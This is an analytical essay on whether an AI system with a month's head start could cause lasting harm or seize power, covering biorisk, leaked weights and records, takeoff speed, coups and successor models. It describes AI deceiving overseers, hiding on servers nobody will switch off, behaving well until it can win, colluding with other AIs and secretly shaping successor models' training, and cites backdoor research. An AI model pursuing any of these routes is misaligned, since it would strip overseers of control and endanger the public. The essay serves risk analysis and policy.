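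An AI agent would also need people to do the physical work. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, biological attacks are rare partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the necessary expertise and resources. A rogue AI might have the expertise, but it would have to recruit or deceive people with laboratory skills, and any of them could become suspicious and tell someone. Suppliers of synthetic DNA are another obstacle. The United States introduced new rules on orders in 2026, though biosecurity experts gave them only measured praise.

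However, the whole project may not have to fit within the month. People with a working laboratory might have completed most of the work before any AI system joined them, and the system might supply only what they lacked. Physical delay is strong protection against a project that starts from nothing on day 1, but much weaker against one that is nearly finished by then. No trial has measured how much AI would add to a nearly finished project.

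### Information that nobody can recall

Releasing information takes no laboratory and almost no time. Whether the damage lasts depends on what the information is and whether its owner can make it useless.

People can replace a leaked password or access key, but not their medical history. In 2018 an intruder copied patients' records, including notes from therapy sessions, from the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo. Two years later an extortionist published some of the records and demanded money from the patients. More than 30,000 people were affected. A court convicted a man in 2024, but the conviction didn't retrieve the copies.

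In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. If 1,000 people have downloaded a file and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that they all delete it is about 0.004 per cent. On average ten copies survive, and any one of them can be copied again.

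*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine a government's ability to respond. The Fable 5 suspension took under five hours because one company controlled all access. If the weights had leaked, a suspension letter could not have reached everyone running the model on their own computers, and those people could also have removed its safeguards.

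The leak would be permanent, but it might matter less over time. In early 2026 the best models with public weights were less than a year behind the best private ones. If that gap persists, a stolen model gives its new owners an advantage for some months, until anyone can download something similar. They could still do lasting harm with it in that time.

Dangerous technical knowledge remains usable after the AI system that released it is stopped. This weakens the argument that laboratory work is too slow for an AI system to do lasting damage in a month. The system could publish something in that time that other people use over the following years. They would face the same physical obstacles, but they would have more time to overcome them.

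### What takedown duties achieve

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act is a useful test of what the law can do about copies. It gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported intimate image and also requires them to remove known identical copies. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing these duties on 19 May (FTC, 2026). They apply broadly to websites and apps where users post content, and each violation can cost the company $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). FTC (2026) guidance suggests giving every request a number so that victims can track it.

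The 48 hours begin with the request, so the victim first has to find the image. If that takes three days, the image is online for up to five. The victim may then have to repeat the search on other platforms, and a slightly altered version may not count as an identical copy. The duty doesn't cover copies on people's phones, and it is hard to enforce against a foreign website that ignores American law. Court orders against publication have similar limits.

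Removing an image from a few large platforms can still prevent most future viewings, because most people see an image when a platform like that shows it to them. Even if the image never disappears completely, the person in it is much better off if a hundred people see it than if a million do.

The same measure, removing the file from popular sites, does much less to limit the harm from model weights or a dangerous technical secret. It deters casual users, but the harm depends on whether one capable and determined person has a copy, and such a person will look beyond the large platforms.

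### Which barrier matters most

| Harm begun within the month | How likely the system is to manage it in time | Whether the harm lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Unlikely from nothing; more plausible if people have done most of the physical work | Yes |
| Leaked weights of a leading model | Likely if it can copy them out | The copies last; their advantage probably fades |
| Leaked passwords and keys | Likely if it has access | Rarely, if the owners replace them quickly |
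| Leaked medical records or intimate images | Likely if it has access | Yes, though removal limits the number of viewers |
| Published dangerous knowledge | Depends on whether it has any that is new and correct | Yes |

The only dependable way to contain information is to prevent its release. If an AI agent copies a company's model weights or patient files and they spread, the company would have to find everyone who has them. A faster response helps only if it interrupts the copying, which may take hours or less.

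The physical work needed to cause an epidemic is the most important barrier, because it is the main reason to doubt that an AI system could go from a first harmful act to a release in 30 days. An epidemic is also the only harm in the table that could directly kill millions of people. Bad advice is already becoming less of an obstacle as models improve. Laboratories that run experiments automatically could also reduce the need for skilled helpers, so prevention will depend more on the checks that suppliers and laboratory operators make on their customers.

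## Whether a month is enough to take power permanently

Taking power permanently would be much harder for an AI system than deleting records or leaking a secret. It would have to overcome governments and armies and then stop anyone from ever undoing the takeover. The best-known argument that a short lead could be enough comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the first project to build a vastly superhuman AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

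Bostrom's answer depends on the length of what he calls the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that far surpasses people in almost every field. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. If the takeoff lasts a week, a project with a month's lead finishes three weeks before its nearest rival starts. If it lasts two years, the rival finishes only a month after the leader. Bostrom therefore thinks a fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a slow one probably would not, and a moderate one could go either way.

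He describes the speed of the takeoff with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

Once AI systems do much of the research on AI, each improvement adds to the research effort behind the next one. If further improvements stay equally difficult, capability grows exponentially. If their difficulty rises in proportion to capability, it cancels out the added effort, and capability grows at a steady rate. A fast takeoff therefore requires AI that contributes heavily to its own improvement and research problems that don't get much harder.

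Leads in earlier races have rarely brought permanent power. The Soviet Union put a person into space 23 days before the United States did in 1961, and gained mainly prestige. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949, and did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom argues, however, that human leaders have scruples, doubts and colleagues to persuade, and that a superintelligent AI might have none of these.

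### What a month's lead is worth

A lead in time says little about a lead in capability unless one also knows how fast research is moving:

lead in ordinary months = lead in calendar months × speed of research

Here a speed of 1 means the pace of progress before AI accelerated it. Suppose that at this pace the length of task a model can complete doubles every six months, which is close to METR's older long-run trend.

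| Speed of research | A month's lead in ordinary months | How much longer the leader's tasks are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.12 times |
| 2 | 2 | 1.26 times |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 times |
| 100 | 100 | About 100,000 times |

At the ordinary pace, a system with a month's lead can handle tasks 12 per cent longer than its rival can, which is too small an advantage to take power. At ten times that pace, a month's lead equals ten months of ordinary progress, enough to make the rival's model look clearly outdated. The last row extends the trend far beyond anything researchers have observed, so it mainly shows how quickly the trend stops being informative.

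A leader's advantage can also grow while the follower stays exactly one month behind. If both projects move along the same path and research speeds up from 2 to 10 times the ordinary pace, the gap grows from two months of progress at the ordinary pace to ten. The follower can shrink it by copying the leader's published work, hiring its staff or stealing its models.

METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic puts the current speedup at about 2 times. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and conclude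 that AI by itself has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work. They estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. If both figures are right, most of the extra work does not speed up progress, perhaps because experiments have to wait for computing power. The employees may also have misjudged their productivity. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers thought that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

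Whether the speed rises from 2 to 10 depends on bottlenecks. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR was free to disclose which of its conclusions relied on the redacted material, which made it harder for Anthropic to distort the result. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on bottlenecks, which matter most for takeoff speed.

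Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. If AI progress runs at twice its ordinary pace, that gap is equivalent to six months of progress at the ordinary pace, and at ten times the pace it would be equivalent to two and a half years. The top companies' real lead is longer because they use models internally before selling them. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, and METR attributes much of the acceleration in AI progress to them.

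### Forecasts for 2027 and after

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used METR's estimate to predict when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters all now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

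The group's forecasts should carry wide margins of error because they have moved by years within months, though the ones cited here are for different milestones. In December 2025 its model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029, and his model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report.

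Kokotajlo also has a good record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, describes his 2021 predictions as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts much of the new evidence but puts the chance that an AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, warned in November of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He puts the risk at about 50% if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way, but he hopes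 that they won't and that the risk is therefore much lower.

He stresses that no mathematical model supports any of these numbers. In September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He became more worried after October's advances in mathematics, which he thinks exceeded those of the previous decade. In his second lecture, he argued that machine learning resembles mathematics and so might speed up in the same way, although it is messier and needs more computing power (reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026)).

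Christiano and the AI Futures Project forecast when AI might become able to take over, not how long the takeover would take. Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when AI is visibly in charge from an earlier point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. If years pass between the two, people could lose the ability to change the outcome within a month and not notice until much later.

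### The case that AI systems would win

Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them was smarter than a capable person. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He therefore estimates that a company that trained the first AI able to do anything a person can do at a computer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one.

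Because people could switch off the servers running the copies, Karnofsky thinks the copies would look for servers that nobody would switch off. They could recruit people to rent property for them, through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. They could also make a company's data centre appear to be doing its normal work. Once such a base had powerful enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries.

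Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems want to defeat humanity and cooperate with each other. In his scenario, they mostly behave well while companies install them throughout the economy, and they attack only when they expect to win. He compares this to revolutions, in which quiet people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. The fighting might fit into a month, but only because it followed years of growth.

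Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that we can predict that a superintelligence would win, but not how. In the same way, a beginner playing the best chess program can be confident of losing without being able to foresee its moves. If they are right, showing that a particular plan would take longer than a month proves little, because the system would find a better one.

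In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a company wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. The AI wins the trust of executives and politicians, helps them build a robot economy, and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon around 2030. Even in this very fast scenario, more than two years pass between the arrival of superintelligence and the attack. The decisive month is probably much earlier, in 2027, when the company decides to continue despite evidence that its AI is deceiving it.

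### Electricity, chips and workers

The comparison with chess leaves out the resources each side has. Even the best chess program can't win with only a king. An AI system at present depends on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips. Without them, it would run short of electricity, working data centres and new chips at very different times.

Without grid electricity, a data centre can run on its backup generators for perhaps a day or two before it needs more fuel. Chips last much longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, the chips and their memory caused about 200 interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one for every 80 chips, and staff could fix some of the faults. A system could therefore last a month without new chips. To stay in power for decades, it would need chip factories, which take years to build and rely on specialised suppliers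 in many countries.

The system would not have to replace all these workers to seize power. Most of them would probably keep the electricity on during a crisis, since they need it too. But as long as the system relied on them, they could refuse to work once they understood what was happening. So the need for human labour is a modest obstacle to taking power within a month and a much larger one to keeping it forever. How soon robots can do the work is one of the main disagreements behind the dispute.

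The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that an AI system would take a long time to gain power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are costly. They had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of improvement needed safe trials on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They expect an organisation to want to see an AI system work reliably on less important tasks before giving it much power.

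They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, so that society can absorb attacks and accidents that nobody has foreseen in detail. This advice is still fairly good even if they are wrong about speed, because a country with spare power equipment and offline backups is harder to coerce.

The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users, rather than careful hospitals and courts, determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. In its scenario only three groups have to adopt AI quickly: AI companies, governments and armed forces. The AI companies have few rules to slow them down, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them. The project also argues that learning from real-world trials need not take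 two decades, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

That is a strong reply about how fast people start using AI, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for advice still controls the treatment. Such survey figures show that AI has influence, which could matter a great deal if a president asks for advice, but they don't show that it can act without people. The weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that slow adoption protects people only while it is under way. If armed forces had spent ten years installing an AI system in their drones, the system could use those drones on the first day of its month's head start.

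### Whether other AI systems would defend people

In a July 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted most of *AI 2027* for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover the world with factories by 2030, others should be able to protect people in the meantime. Buildings could have air filters, sensors and germ-killing lamps, and individuals could have AI systems loyal to them on their own devices. He thought a biological attack would still be terrible but probably wouldn't kill everyone. He also warned that relying on a single dominant AI to be safe could be more dangerous than having several.

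Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that defenders could block any particular attack if a friendly AI of similar strength helped them, but he doubts that there would be one. If the leading AI were six months ahead, he fears that it would find a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of those companies would need an AI that was truly on people's side, and he expects that the extra work of building one would delay a company by more than three months.

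Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that a six-month lead might not matter, because building factories, robots and weapons takes years and the defender would have time to respond. This is convincing for an attack that needs new factories, but an attack within a month would have to use computers, drones and laboratories that already existed. A defender could not fit filters to the world's buildings in that time, so defences like Buterin's would have to be in place before the month began.

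Several strong AI systems might also cooperate against people. Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors, thinks that if none of the systems cared about people, they would probably work together and divide the gains. Another participant in the discussion suggested that one system might do better by helping humanity defeat the others in return for a large share of future resources. A third answered that people couldn't enforce such a deal against a superintelligence or check that it was keeping its promises.

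In the July 2026 intrusion, some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, which is a little evidence that even copies of one model don't automatically cooperate with each other. But the refusals did not end the attack. A defender also needs computers, access and the authority to act, so a downloadable model three months behind the leader is not a defence by itself.

### Coups led by people

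An AI system may not need to overcome a state if it can help someone already inside it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could use advanced AI to seize power. It considers AI that surpasses top experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and identifies three dangers.

- **Open loyalty to one person.** Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only the leader would no longer need their consent.
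- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could build AI systems that appear to serve the public but follow a hidden master, perhaps after an army has tested and accepted them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack while everyone else had weaker systems.

An AI with its own goals could also take part in a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader might stage one with AI systems that only seemed obedient, and later lose power to them.

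Past coups show that the seizure of power itself takes well under a month. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. About half of the attempts therefore failed within a week.

| Attempt | Outcome | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, May 1926 | Dictatorship, ended by another coup | Almost 48 years |
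| Greece, April 1967 | Military rule | 7 years |
| Chile, September 1973 | Military rule | 16.5 years |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Collapsed | 3 days |
| Venezuela, April 2002 | President returned | About 2 days |
| Burkina Faso, September 2015 | Government restored | About a week |
| South Korea, December 2024 | President withdrew martial law after parliament's vote | About 6 hours |

The coups in Portugal, Greece and Chile did lasting damage by the third test, which is whether the damage takes years to repair. The plotters in Chile controlled the capital within a day. Taking power legally can be almost as quick. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and suspended basic civil liberties 29 days later. Within 52 days of becoming chancellor, he had a law that let his government rule without parliament.

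None of these regimes was permanent, though. The quick failures happened mostly because people refused to cooperate. In Moscow in 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the parliament building. In Seoul, lawmakers climbed fences to get past the police and voted against martial law, while many soldiers held back. Even successful dictators eventually die, lose wars or lose the support of their own officers.

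AI could remove several of these limits. AI soldiers loyal to one person would not refuse to fire, and AI workers would make a general strike pointless. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely. Other countries might still be able to intervene if the ruler controlled only one state, but a leader who seized power in the country with the most advanced AI might become strong enough to dominate the others.

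All this requires AI far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025, and the first two dangers also require governments and armies to have given AI important positions. A plotter could not create an automated army in a month, but could take over an existing one much faster. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. These rules have to be in place before armies automate, because a leader who already commands the machines can ignore the rules.

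### Influence over successor models

An AI system might also gain lasting influence without fighting anyone, by shaping the models that replace it. Suppose a company uses an AI system for research, and for one month the system secretly alters the next model's training so that the new model will share its goals. The company then retires the old system on schedule. The new model helps train another and passes the goals on again. In *AI 2027*, the AI tries this. Under the definitions used here, switching off the original system would not end the head start, because it would not be an effective stop.

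Davidson and colleagues describe the same process directed by a person. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that, until a loyal system reached the armed forces. If AI had already replaced most of the employees, there might be nobody else who knew.

A month is long enough to affect at least part of a training run. The three internal models that METR examined at Anthropic finished training within about four months of each other. How long the influence would last depends on how reliably each generation passes it on. If each one does so with probability q, the chance that it survives n generations is

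P(influence survives) = q^n

| Chance of passing it on each time | After 6 generations | After 12 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 53 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 94 per cent | 89 per cent |

An accidental quirk might fade quickly, but a system that understood the training process could check whether its successor had acquired its goals and try again if not, which would raise q towards 1. The companies would be trying to lower q with new data, audits and design changes.

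Some experiments suggest that hidden traits can be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked only when both models started from the same base model, so changing the base model should stop the trait from being passed on. In both studies people planted the trait deliberately, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a plan to take power.

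The most important disagreement is probably whether such preparation would stay hidden, because hidden preparation could make the other obstacles much smaller. Davidson and Kokotajlo debated a version of this question. Kokotajlo fears that a deceptive AI would quietly neglect the defensive technologies that could stop it. Davidson suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences, asking human experts for 50 of their own, and being suspicious if the AI has missed a good one. Kokotajlo replied that experts can already list many reforms that AI companies have not made, and nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions. People would find it just as hard to agree that an AI was acting in bad faith rather than making different choices.

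Finnveden argued, and Kokotajlo conceded, that the test would work better on a company whose staff already distrusted their AI. It will become harder to carry out if people lose track of how their models are made. Christiano expects large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. An AI reviewer would be of little use if the suspect system had helped to train it.

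A company that discovered the tampering could go back to an older model and retrain its successors. It would need to have kept the older model, the data and the training code, and to know when the tampering began. It would also lose all the progress it had made since then, while its competitors kept theirs. If progress were ten times faster than usual, going back three months would erase two and a half years of ordinary progress, which would give managers a strong reason to dismiss the evidence of tampering as too weak.
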